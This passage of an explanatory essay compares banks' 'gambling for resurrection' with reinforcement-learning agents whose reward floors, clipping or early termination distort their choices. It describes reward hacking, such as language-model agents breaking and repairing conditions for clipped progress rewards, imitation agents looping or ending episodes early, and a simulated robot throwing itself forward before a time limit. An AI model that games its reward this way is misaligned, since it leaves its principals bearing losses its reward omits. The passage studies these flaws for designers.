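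The same problem can make a distressed bank appear to grow safer. Ben-David and colleagues compare volatility over four quarters with volatility a year later. If one of the first four quarters was bad, it has dropped out of the calculation by then, so measured risk falls even if the bank has done nothing. They identified distressed banks partly by their low Z-scores, which are often due to such a quarter, and this makes a later improvement even more likely. They report broadly similar results when they select banks by capital alone, which answers part of the objection. But the cuts in lending and dividends are better evidence of caution than the fall in volatility, because they required a decision by the banks.

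Another of their measures is a bank's assets weighted by how risky regulators consider them. In the later period, distressed banks reduced this figure by about 7 per cent of their total assets. Their total assets also fell by nearly 8 per cent, so much of the reduction may have come from the banks shrinking rather than from a safer mix of loans.

Purchases show more directly what a bank or insurer chose. Kirti (2018), in *When gambling for resurrection is too risky*, examined the bonds that 50 large American life insurers bought between 2005 and 2014. He classed 24 of the insurers as hit hard by the financial crisis because they had cut dividends sharply, lost a lot of capital or issued new shares. Bonds that investors consider riskier usually have to offer a higher yield, or annual return. During and after the crisis, yields on the hard-hit insurers' purchases were about 0.3 percentage points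 lower, relative to yields on the other insurers' purchases, than they had been before it.

These insurers also reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates. They had promised payments so far into the future that a fall in rates raised the value of their debts by more than that of their assets. The average gap was about 40 per cent, and the hard-hit insurers narrowed theirs by 8 percentage points. Banks usually have the opposite exposure, because their loans last longer than their deposits. Kirti found that, among 54 large banks, the 25 hit hard lengthened their loans less than the others did, and during the crisis their property lending grew by about one percentage point less per quarter. Insurers and banks therefore reduced their risk by changing the length of their assets in opposite directions, which a shared bet on interest rates would not explain.

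Peydró, Polo and colleagues (2020), in *Risk mitigating versus risk shifting*, used even more detailed data, covering every bond held by every Italian bank each month. Compared with well-capitalised banks, poorly capitalised banks shifted towards lower-yielding bonds when stress rose in the market for loans between banks. For a one-standard-deviation rise in stress and a one-standard-deviation difference in yield, the shift exceeded 17 per cent of average net purchases. The result holds for the crises of 2007–2013 and the COVID-19 crisis.

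Even this measure can miss a gamble if a bank buys many bonds that are likely to fail together. Earlier studies of the European debt crisis, such as Acharya and Steffen (2015), found that fragile banks in distressed countries bought more government debt. Peydró and colleagues reply that these studies can't show which bonds the banks chose. The two findings are compatible, since a weak Italian bank could choose the lowest-yielding Italian government bonds and still hold too much Italian debt. Peydró and colleagues' main result still holds when they account for how closely a new bond moves with the rest of the bank's portfolio.

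A bank can also gamble by keeping a risk it should have sold, or by giving up protection against that risk. When American interest rates rose in 2022, banks' long-term bonds and loans lost value. Banks can protect themselves with interest-rate swaps, contracts that pay them when rates rise. In *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks During the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) found that swaps protected only about 6 per cent of the banking system's assets. The banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges as rates rose. If rates had then fallen, their shareholders would have kept the gain, while creditors and the deposit insurer would have borne much of the loss from a further rise.

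This is some of the most suggestive recent evidence of gambling, and a study of bond purchases alone would miss it. But selling a profitable hedge also lets a bank report the profit at once, so some of these banks may have wanted to look healthier and paid too little attention to the risk. Rampini, Viswanathan and Vuillemey (2020) reported in an earlier paper, *Risk Management in Financial Institutions*, that banks hedge less after losses, but the *Journal of Finance* later retracted the paper, so it can't settle the matter.

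### Are regulators responsible for the caution?

Distressed banks may cut their risks only because regulators make them. In 1991, after the thrift crisis, Congress required regulators to intervene early when a bank's capital fell too low. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks behaved similarly before and after this change, and their results held when they left out the banks subject to the new restrictions.

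Kirti tested whether capital requirements were the reason, as did Peydró and colleagues. Regulators sort bonds into broad classes and require the same capital for every bond in a class, so an insurer or bank that cared only about the requirement would have no reason to avoid the riskier bonds within a class. Yet the hard-hit insurers avoided them. Among the safest class of corporate bonds, an extra percentage point of yield was associated with a fall of 22 to 30 percentage points in these insurers' share of purchases, compared with the years before the crisis. The Italian banks' shift was strongest among Italian government bonds, for which regulators required no capital.

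Regulators can also apply pressure in private. Kirti thinks this is unlikely to explain the insurers' behavior, because individual states regulate them and would have had to coordinate closely. Peydró and colleagues checked the dates of the Bank of Italy's on-site inspections and found the same shift among banks that weren't under inspection at the time. The shift was strong only among banks with above-median market power, measured by how far their prices exceeded their costs. These banks had more future profits to lose, which is good evidence for the franchise value explanation.

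None of these tests rules out the possibility that supervision restrained banks in general. As Peydró and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison between banks can't detect an effect common to all of them. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found no sign that banks with more insured deposits took more risk, and suggested that the threat of early intervention had cancelled out the incentive. The thrifts faced much less of a threat because their insurer couldn't afford to close them. Weak supervision is therefore a plausible reason why gambling seems to have been more common among thrifts than among the banks in later studies.

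### Distressed banks that were not yet failing

Most of the distressed banks in these studies were not about to fail. A bank that met Ben-David and colleagues' definition of distress was 18 to 19 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years, but it still had a good chance of surviving. Its reported capital could be as high as 6 per cent of assets in the earlier period and nearly 8 per cent in the later one. Shareholders in a bank with that much capital would bear a substantial loss before the insurer paid anything, and would usually have a franchise to protect. Kirti also allows that gambling might begin only after larger shocks than those he studied.

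Correia and colleagues found that failing banks rely more and more on expensive funding that lenders are quick to withdraw, such as time deposits and loans from financial markets. A bank in the worst 5 per cent for both this reliance and its risk of insolvency has a more than 25 per cent chance of failing within three years. This pattern is consistent with gambling, because a gambling bank would pay more for funding. But it doesn't prove gambling, because an insolvent bank may also have to pay more just to replace the depositors who leave.

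It is also possible that a minority of banks gamble even if banks on average do not. Ben-David and colleagues say some banks probably did gamble, and they cite two studies that suggest this. Baldursson and Portes (2013) found that banks in Iceland refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other large borrowers after market conditions worsened in August 2007. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap (2017) studied Italian banks whose profits had collapsed and found that only about a third recovered, namely those that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

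The Italian result shows why a study that follows only surviving banks would overstate banks' caution. Ben-David and colleagues tested for this bias by looking one quarter ahead, when few of the distressed banks had failed. Capital ratios were already rising at about the same pace, so the disappearance of failed banks probably doesn't explain their main result.

Many of the worst risks were also taken before the distress began. Insurers that the crisis hit hard had bought more mortgage-backed securities in 2005 than other insurers had. These securities carried the same capital requirement as safe corporate bonds and paid more, but rating agencies later downgraded many of them severely. Similarly, Correia and colleagues found that banks often expand their lending rapidly in the years before the losses that ruin them. Limited liability and deposit insurance may have encouraged that lending,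 but a bank that is still growing and solvent is not gambling for resurrection. A regulator who watches only for desperate bets by weak banks would miss the period when much of the damage begins.

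## When does a reward floor change what an agent chooses?

Shareholders' limited liability comes from the law, while an agent's reward floor comes from the engineers who train it, usually for reasons unrelated to risk. Large rewards can make training unstable, so engineers often clip them, replacing any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. The bottom of the range is then a reward floor, and the top limits what the agent can gain in one step.

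### Why engineers clip rewards

Many agents use a neural network to predict the return from each action. Training compares each prediction with what followed and adjusts the network more when the error is larger. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that doubling the numbers to be predicted quadruples the adjustments to every layer except the last. A single huge reward can therefore undo much of what the network has learned.

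The problem is worse if the same settings have to work for many tasks. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2015) describes training an agent called DQN to play games on the Atari 2600, an early home console. The reward was the change in score, which is at most one point at a time in Pong but can be 1,600 points for eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

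Van Hasselt and colleagues later measured the effect of clipping, using an improved DQN on 57 games. After they excluded the most extreme 5 per cent of games, the typical size of the adjustments to the network varied between games by a factor of more than a million without clipping and almost 10,000 with it. Without clipping, any single learning rate was far too high for some games or far too low for others. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that when standard methods were used to train a single agent on all 57 games without clipping, the agent learned nothing on at least half of them.

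Clipping can also protect an agent from noisy measurements. Some noise is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are common enough to make an average unreliable even after many observations. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) adds such noise to MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Their agent, Heavy-DQN, treats a reward as zero if its size exceeds a threshold, which rises as the agent gains experience of similar situations. Over 24 runs with different random seeds, Heavy-DQN did better than both an agent with no clipping and one with the best fixed range they found, −5 to 5. The other two agents got stuck in poor policies.

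Discarding extreme rewards worked here because the extremes were only noise. If a loss of 100 were real, Heavy-DQN would at first count it as zero, which is more lenient than a floor. With the settings that worked best in the experiment, the agent would start counting that loss after trying the action about 8,400 times in similar situations. A rising threshold is still better in this respect than a fixed floor, because with a fixed floor the agent would never learn the size of the loss.

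Rewards can also be noisy when they come from another neural network that is still learning. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested clipping in this setting, with mostly good results. Clipping helped an agent discover about 23 more skills with one form of reward, but lowered accuracy on a counting task by about 3.5 per cent with another.

In work on language models, "clipping" usually means limiting how far one round of training can change the probability of each word, rather than putting a floor under the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this limit keeps the new policy close to the old one.

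### What clipping did to the Atari agents

An agent whose rewards are clipped to the range from −1 to 1 receives the same reward for a large gain as for a small one. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man did not prefer ghosts to pellets, which are worth far less. Since most Atari rewards are larger than one point, clipping in effect made the agents maximise how often they scored, regardless of how much.

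The ceiling matters as much as the floor here. Just as a floor adds the expected excess loss to an option's value, a ceiling takes away the expected excess gain, the part of a gain above the ceiling. The clipped value of an option is therefore

true expected value + expected excess loss − expected excess gain.

Suppose an action gains 2 points nine times in ten and loses 100 otherwise. It loses 8.2 on average, but after rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, it appears to gain 0.8. The reverse gamble, which loses 2 nine times in ten and gains 100 otherwise, gains 8.2 on average but appears to lose 0.8. Clipping at both ends therefore makes frequent small wins with a rare disaster look good and long shots look bad, so it doesn't make an agent gamble in general.

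In most Atari games, players mainly gain points rather than lose them, so the ceiling probably had more effect than the floor. In Time Pilot, an agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and moved the game to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this the safer strategy, and it scored more in the long run. They attribute the result partly to both agents discounting rewards so heavily that they planned only about a dozen seconds ahead.

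To avoid clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the numbers the network has to predict, and uses that estimate to rescale them. Whenever the estimate changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back to game points. The agent can then learn from the full reward without enormous updates to the network. It did at least as well as the agent trained on clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts.

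Reward clipping was a good rule of thumb for Atari, even though it changed the task. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) say in *Return-based Scaling* that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. But in their comparison it had a clearly higher average score than the other ways of handling scale. They say this is because many Atari games are designed so that a player who collects many rewards of any size will do well. A designer can't count on this in other tasks, especially where large losses are possible.

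Later Atari agents mostly moved away from clipping. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes squashing, which compresses large values, as the dominant method for agents that learn from unclipped rewards. Those agents included Agent57, the strongest Atari agent at the time.

For language models that act as agents, scale is less of a problem because the reward is usually bounded. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as checking automatically whether each attempt succeeded, then comparing several attempts at the same task. A failed attempt typically gets zero however much damage it did, so pass-or-fail scoring has a built-in floor (a later section covers its effects).

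### One large loss or many small ones

A designer can put a floor under the reward for each step or under the return for the whole episode. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in an episode, and the floor is at −c, the agent's return is

max(r₁, −c) + max(r₂, −c) + … with a floor on each step, and

max(r₁ + r₂ + …, −c) with a floor on the whole episode.

These can lead to different choices. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent must choose between one loss of 100 and ten separate losses of 2.

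| | True loss | Floor of −1 on each step | Floor of −10 on the episode | Floor of −50 on the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss of 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Ten losses of 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With a floor of −1 on each step, the agent chooses a single loss of 100 over ten small losses that total 20. Neither option involves chance, so a floor on each step can lead an agent to a bad choice without gambling. The floor favours concentrated losses because the loss in each step counts for at most 1. To get the right choice, the designer would have to move the floor below −20, although each of the ten small losses is much smaller than 20.

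A reward floor changes the best policy in the Atari game Asterix, whose score counter has only six digits. Schaul and colleagues explain that the score returns to zero when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in one step. Without a floor, the best policy is to stop scoring just before that happens. With a floor of −1, the agent loses no more from the reset than it gains from its next clipped reward, so it has every reason to keep scoring.

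Removing the floor may not solve the problem, because the agent still has to learn from such a rare and extreme event. In the same study, an agent using Pop-Art on Asterix repeatedly collapsed to low scores. Pop-Art adapts its scale quickly, so the huge loss distorted its estimates.

A floor on the whole episode doesn't favour concentrated losses in this way, since it applies only to the total. But it makes the agent's choice depend on what has already happened. Suppose the floor is at −50 and the agent has lost 45, with one decision left. It can stop, or take a bet that gains 10 or loses 20 with equal chance. The bet loses 5 on average, but with the floor the agent would end with −35 or −50, an average of −42.5, which is better than the −45 it has now. At the start of an episode, the agent would refuse that bet if it were the only decision to make.

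If the floor of −50 applied to each step instead, the loss from the bet would never reach it, and the agent would refuse the bet no matter how much it had already lost. Only the floor on the episode gives an agent that is behind a reason to gamble. The budget that Jarne Ornia and colleagues study has a similar effect.

### Curves that flatten at the bottom

A reward can have much the same effect as a floor without a sharp cut-off. One example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any score x into a number between 0 and 1:

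σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid is convex below zero, where it flattens towards 0, and concave above zero, where it flattens towards 1. Suppose a safe action scores −3 for certain, and a risky one scores −1 or −7 with equal chance. The risky action averages −4, which is worse. But the sigmoid turns the safe score into 0.047 and the risky scores into 0.269 and 0.001, an average of 0.135, so the agent chooses the risky action.

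With positive scores, the agent makes the opposite mistake and prefers a certain 3 to an even chance of 1 or 7, which averages 4. The certain 3 becomes a reward of 0.953, while the gamble's average reward is 0.865. An agent with this reward would gamble when its prospects are poor and be too cautious when they are good, although the designer never set a floor or a ceiling.

Squashing functions also compress losses, though usually less severely. A common kind is close to a square root for large values. If an agent counts a loss of x as √x, a certain loss of 9 counts as 3, while a one-in-five chance of losing 100 counts as only 2. The agent takes the gamble even though it loses 20 on average. But if the possible loss were 10,000, the gamble would count as 20 and the agent would refuse it. With a floor, increasing a loss that had already reached the floor would not change the agent's choice.

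A sigmoid is closer to a floor in this respect. It gives a score of −7 a higher reward than a score of −10, but the difference is less than 0.001, which an agent that learns from noisy experience may never detect.

### When does a floor do harm?

A reward floor is harmless if no action's reward would fall below it. In Pong, for example, no reward is below −1, so a floor of −1 changes nothing. But the designer has to consider every action the agent could try, not only those a sensible agent would take. A floor that has no effect under the present policy may matter if the agent later discovers an action with much larger losses.

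As with a borrower's projects, the actions must also differ enough in excess loss to outweigh the difference in their true value. Suppose the agent uses equipment that costs 5 per step whatever it does, and the floor is at −1. The excess loss is then 4 for every action, so the floor doesn't favour one action over another within a step, but it does affect how long the agent takes. Finishing two steps sooner saves the principal 10 but the agent only 2, so the agent may take a detour for a reward that isn't worth the delay to the principal.

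Finally, the principal, or someone else the designer cares about, has to bear the excess loss. In Zhuang and Sui's experiment, the extreme rewards were harmless measurement errors, so discarding them brought the agent's reward closer to what the designer wanted. If a reward of −500 instead records a broken machine, a floor of −1 leaves 499 of the loss out of the agent's reward. The agent can't distinguish the two cases, so a designer who finds an occasional −500 needs to know what caused it before deciding whether to clip it.

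Even when all these conditions hold, removing the floor may not make the agent more careful. If a disaster is so rare that it never happens in training, the agent has no experience of it to learn from, with or without a floor. The floor matters most for losses that do occur in training but count for too little.

### Why normalising afterwards doesn't help

Training methods often normalise rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This can't recover a difference that a floor has removed. With a floor of −1, losses of 5 and 500 both become −1, and any calculation that uses only the floored rewards must treat them the same.

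Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and receives 1, 1, −5 and −500.

| True reward | Normalised | Floored at −1, then normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.56 | −1 |
| −500 | −1.73 | −1 |

With the floor, the agent learns to avoid the last two attempts equally. Without it, the agent learns that the last attempt was far worse, but it can barely tell the third from the two successes because the huge loss stretches the scale. This is a good reason for engineers to want a floor.

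The table also shows that normalising by the standard deviation of a small group of attempts limits how much one disaster can count, even if nobody has clipped the reward. In a group of n attempts, the normalised reward can't go below −√(n − 1), which is −1.73 for four attempts and −2.65 for eight, the number Chen and colleagues use for most of their tasks. If the loss of 500 became a loss of 50,000, its normalised value would still be about −1.73. Pop-Art avoids much of this problem because it preserves the network's predictions in real points when the scale changes.

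### Breaking something in order to repair it

A floor on each step can also reward an agent for causing damage and then undoing it. Suppose an agent loses 8 in one step and gains 5 in the next, with a floor of −1. Its net loss is 3, but it receives −1 + 5 = 4. It would do best to lose as much as possible at once and win it back in smaller amounts.

Chen and colleagues found this problem in their own method, which gives language-model agents extra rewards for progress during a task. They divide each task into conditions, some of which depend on others. In a household task, for example, the agent must find an object before picking it up, and pick it up before putting it in the right place. After each attempt, another language model marks the steps at which the agent met a condition, broke it or repaired it. A formula turns these marks into a progress score between 0 and 1, in which a condition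 counts for less if another condition it depends on is broken.

The reward for a step is the change in the progress score. Without clipping, these changes add up to the final score, so an agent that breaks something and restores it gains nothing. But Chen and colleagues usually clipped each change to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the extra rewards on a similar scale to the reward for finishing the task.

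Suppose a task is a chain of three conditions and the agent has met them all. The agent then breaks the first condition, repairs it, and establishes it again in a separate step.

| Step | Progress score afterwards | True change | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Establish it again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
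| Whole cycle | | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent is back where it started but has gained 0.3. Rewards are limited equally in both directions, so the gain comes entirely from the timing. The damage happens in one step, and the floor removes 0.53 of it, while the recovery is spread over two steps, so the ceiling removes only 0.23. If the agent repaired the condition and established it again in the same step, it would get 0.3 only once and gain nothing overall.

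Chen and colleagues checked whether agents learned to exploit this. In three training runs on household tasks, with 57,600 attempts, an agent broke and repaired a condition in only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of attempts. The rate rose somewhat in the middle of training and then fell. On average, clipping lowered the total reward for an attempt by 0.003 to 0.004, because it cut large gains more than large losses.

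This is good evidence that the flaw did little damage in those runs, but it isn't a hard test of whether an agent would exploit it. The agents received the extra rewards only in failed attempts, so a cycle in a successful attempt earned them nothing extra. The marks were also unreliable. When the same language model marked 1,000 failed attempts twice, the two sets of marks agreed less on repairs than on anything else, so an agent couldn't count on being rewarded for one. A stronger agent with longer training and a more reliable marker would have a better chance of finding the cycle.

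Clipping may have reduced performance even though the agents didn't exploit it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small model bought the right product in 63.0 per cent of tasks with clipping at 0.3, and in 67.7 per cent without it. Leaving a suitable product without buying it can break several conditions at once, and the floor removes much of the resulting loss from the reward. But the ceiling also reduces the reward for opening a good product, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

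An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a higher floor can do more damage. They rewarded an agent for progress on household tasks but didn't penalise it for losing progress, which amounts to a floor of zero on each step. Between the first and second halves of training, the number of rewarded events per attempt doubled from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 per cent. We would expect this if the agent had learned to undo and repeat its progress, although they don't report how many of the extra rewards were earned this way. An agent that was also penalised for losing progress didn't show this decline.

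## When does ending an episode early invite recklessness?

A designer can cap an agent's losses without a reward floor by terminating the episode, after which no more reward is counted. Many tasks end this way, as when a simulated robot falls over or a game character dies, and stopping a hopeless attempt also saves training time. But termination sets the agent's later reward to zero, which may be better or worse than what it would have received by continuing.

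### The sign of the future

Ending an episode early makes an agent careful only if its continuation value V, the reward it expects from continuing, is positive. An agent with a V of 80 loses that 80 when the episode ends, even if the designer has set no penalty. When V is negative, termination lets the agent avoid an expected loss, so an agent with a V of −30 is better off by 30 if the episode ends.

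An agent with a valuable future resembles a bank with a high franchise value, while one with a negative future is closer to the borrower with limited liability. If an agent can end the episode at any time for a penalty of P, its position is worth at least

max(V, −P),

which has the same form as the borrower's payoff, with the penalty in place of the collateral.

The future can still have positive value for an agent that is penalized at every step. Suppose a job carries a penalty of 1 a step for 50 steps and then gives a reward of 100. Without discounting, it is worth 50 at the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is worth about 21, and with γ = 0.9 about −9, because the reward comes too late to count for much. A designer who lowers γ to make training easier could therefore give the agent a reason to end the episode early.

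### A crash worth risking

Suppose a delivery robot can take a careful route that costs 1 a step for 50 steps and then pays 20, a total of −30. A reckless route takes only 5 steps. It succeeds with probability 0.2, and otherwise the robot crashes, which ends the episode with a penalty of 10. On average, the reckless route is worth

−5 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −9.

The agent chooses the reckless route, although it will crash four times in five. If the principal really loses 100 in a crash, this is the wrong choice, since the reckless route is worth −81 to the principal and the careful one −30. The agent bears only 10 of that loss. The other 90 averages 72 over all attempts at the reckless route, which is the difference between the route's value to the agent (−9) and its value to the principal (−81).

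With a penalty of P, the reckless route is worth −1 − 0.8P to the agent, so the agent prefers the careful route only if P is above 36.25. The threshold rises with the length of the careful route. A penalty of 50 is enough here, but if the careful route took 90 steps, it would be worth −70, and the agent would again prefer the reckless route, worth −41.

If the principal really loses only 10 from a crash, the agent is right to take the reckless route, because the principal also benefits from the steps it saves.

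The incentive to crash also changes during the episode. At the start, the agent would lose 10 by crashing at once and 30 by taking the careful route. With five steps of the careful route left, it can expect −5 + 20 = 15 from continuing, so a crash, which still loses 10, would leave it 25 worse off.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the choice. If the designer adds 2 per step, the careful route is worth 70 and the reckless one 1. The choice changes only because the routes differ in length. If both took 50 steps, each would gain 100 and the agent would choose as before. But the agent now earns 1 for every step it takes, so it would prefer a careful route of 60 steps to one of 50.

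### Quitting and gambling

An agent may be able to escape a bad future without gambling. Suppose the robot can also crash on purpose in its first step, for a return of −1 − P.

| Crash penalty | Careful route | Crash on purpose | Reckless route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | −11 | −9 | reckless |
| 32 | −30 | −33 | −26.6 | reckless |
| 40 | −30 | −41 | −33 | careful |

Quitting early doesn't depend on chance, because the agent knows exactly what it will get, whereas gambling requires an uncertain outcome. Here, a one-in-five chance of earning 20 makes the reckless route better than a deliberate crash. At a penalty of 32, the agent would never crash on purpose but accepts an 80 per cent chance of crashing, so a designer who tested only for deliberate crashes would miss the recklessness.

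If the robot could stop without penalty or damage, it would do that instead of gambling, since zero is better than −9. With these rewards, the principal should also prefer stopping, because the downsides of both routes outweigh their benefits. Gambling is therefore more likely when an agent has no safe way to stop with little or no penalty, much as a bank is more likely to gamble when its safe choice leads to certain failure.

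### Agents that copy an expert

Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert instead of from a reward that a designer has written. In a common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and a formula turns D into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive, though both give more reward for acting like the expert.

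*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that adversarial imitation learning methods implicitly give zero reward once an episode has ended. An agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if its reward formula gives positive rewards, and by ending it if the formula gives negative ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these incentives survival bias and termination bias.

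Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a three-state task. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move. The step back earns about zero, because the expert never does it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With their figures and γ = 0.99, the path with one loop earns 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's path, even though it is a worse imitation.

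Jena and colleagues measured both biases in small grid worlds. To separate these biases from imitation, they fixed D at 0.5 in some runs, so that the agent received the same reward whatever it did. With the negative formula, this agent reached the goal in every test in an empty room, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. With the positive formula, agents almost never completed any of the five tasks, even when D came from a trained network.

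The negative formula did worse when the agent could end the episode without doing the task. In one grid world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only opening the red one counted as success. With D fixed at 0.5, the agent went to the nearest door and succeeded in 25 or 38 per cent of tests (the paper gives both figures). When D came from a trained network, the success rate rose to 93 per cent, so information about the expert largely outweighed the bias.

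Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. Jena and colleagues found that their own version of this method succeeded in only 26 per cent of tests with the four doors. They suggest that the method can't distinguish good endings from bad ones, because every ending leads to the same final state. They did better with the formula log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of tests across the five tasks.

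But that formula doesn't work everywhere. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a good imitation gets about 1.

| Formula | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
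| Never positive | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Either sign | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The first four robots can end an episode early, for example by falling over. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run until the time limit, so the sign of the reward hardly matters for them. Kostrikov and colleagues had offered a likely explanation for why the formula that can take either sign failed. Early in training, the second network can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and the agent learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate the expert.

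Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that the positive formula works well in tasks where the agent should survive, such as robot walking, although Wang presents its success as a conflict with their results. A high score in such a task may partly reflect survival bias. The bonus for surviving can also be too large. Another of Wang's formulas gave a reward of at least 1 per step however poor the imitation, and scored about zero on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d.

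*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests for these biases. The agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps earned +1, but did worse than random choices when steps earned −1. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who used only one of the tests could easily have mistaken the bias for skill.

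Freire and colleagues test for gambling separately, using a safe route that leads to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the same reward or to a loss of 100. The only algorithm that did badly, an older method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in effect assumes that an agent can choose to be lucky. Losses in this test are not capped, and a bad outcome doesn't end the episode. The DERAIL results are therefore good evidence that agents quit early, but they don't show whether an agent would gamble to escape, as the delivery robot does.

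### A pendulum that falls on purpose

The same problem can arise when a designer writes the reward by hand. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. At every step, the controller receives a penalty that grows with the pendulum's lean and the motor's effort. The controller has a single setting, θ, and the motor's push is θ times the angle of lean. The best θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright.

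They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This created a false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the total cost was lower than at nearby settings but higher than at the best one. At θ = 0.5, the motor pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is leaning, which ends the episode and stops the costs. Training that improves a controller in small steps can get stuck at this setting. Because the pendulum moves without any randomness, this is an example of quitting early rather than gambling.

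Balancing is still the best policy here, because a controller that keeps the pendulum upright receives almost no penalty per step. A poor controller receives a large penalty at every step, so its continuation value is well below zero. Early in training, an agent may therefore have a reason to quit. That reason would disappear if the agent became good at the task, but quitting can prevent it from getting the practice it needs.

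Termination helped once the rewards were positive. Without it, the controller could settle for letting the pendulum hang down, which requires no effort. With it, a fallen pendulum earned nothing more. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend combining termination with rewards that are never negative, and say that a bonus for each step survived or a penalty for termination can also work. A later section discusses how to choose such penalties.

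### Termination and time limits

Designers also stop episodes for reasons unrelated to the task, such as letting an agent practise from many starting positions. If a robot is supposed to walk indefinitely but training stops it after 1,000 steps, it has neither failed nor finished. At a time-limit cut-off like this, the agent should still count the reward it could have earned afterwards.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to do this for agents that learn to predict their future reward. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and adjusts its prediction towards a target:

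- At termination, the target is r.
- At every other step, including a time-limit cut-off, the target is r + γ·v(s′), where v(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s′.

A common mistake is to use the termination target at a time limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that walking forever is worth 100. At a time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the termination target is just the final reward of 1. If the robot can't observe how much time is left, the same position will sometimes seem worth 100 and sometimes 1, which makes its predictions inaccurate and training unstable.

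If the robot can observe the time, the mistake gives it a reason to be reckless just before the limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, and included the remaining time in its inputs. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. This is the right policy if the task really ends after 300 steps. If the principal wants the robot to keep going, the robot gains a little distance and the principal bears the consequences of the fall.

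They show the same incentive in an even simpler task. An agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns 1 immediately and then costs 1 per step for as long as the episode lasts. The best policy is to jump just before time runs out. If the principal actually has to pay for the trap for another ten steps, the jump loses 9 overall. (The next section explains how a real deadline affects the choice between risk and caution.)

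The correct target at a time limit includes the estimated future value, which removes this incentive. Pardo and colleagues trained another Hopper this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that the same change significantly improved the performance of the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which often reach the time limit. It also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or fail to document it.

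The opposite mistake is to treat a real failure as a time-limit cut-off. If our walking robot falls and can't get up, it should lose nearly all of the 100 it could have earned. With the wrong target, the agent instead adds its estimate of the value of the fallen position. No experience corrects this estimate, because every episode stops there. If the estimate is close to that for a similar upright position, falling will seem almost harmless. An agent can therefore become reckless even when all its rewards are positive.

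### When a supervisor stops the agent

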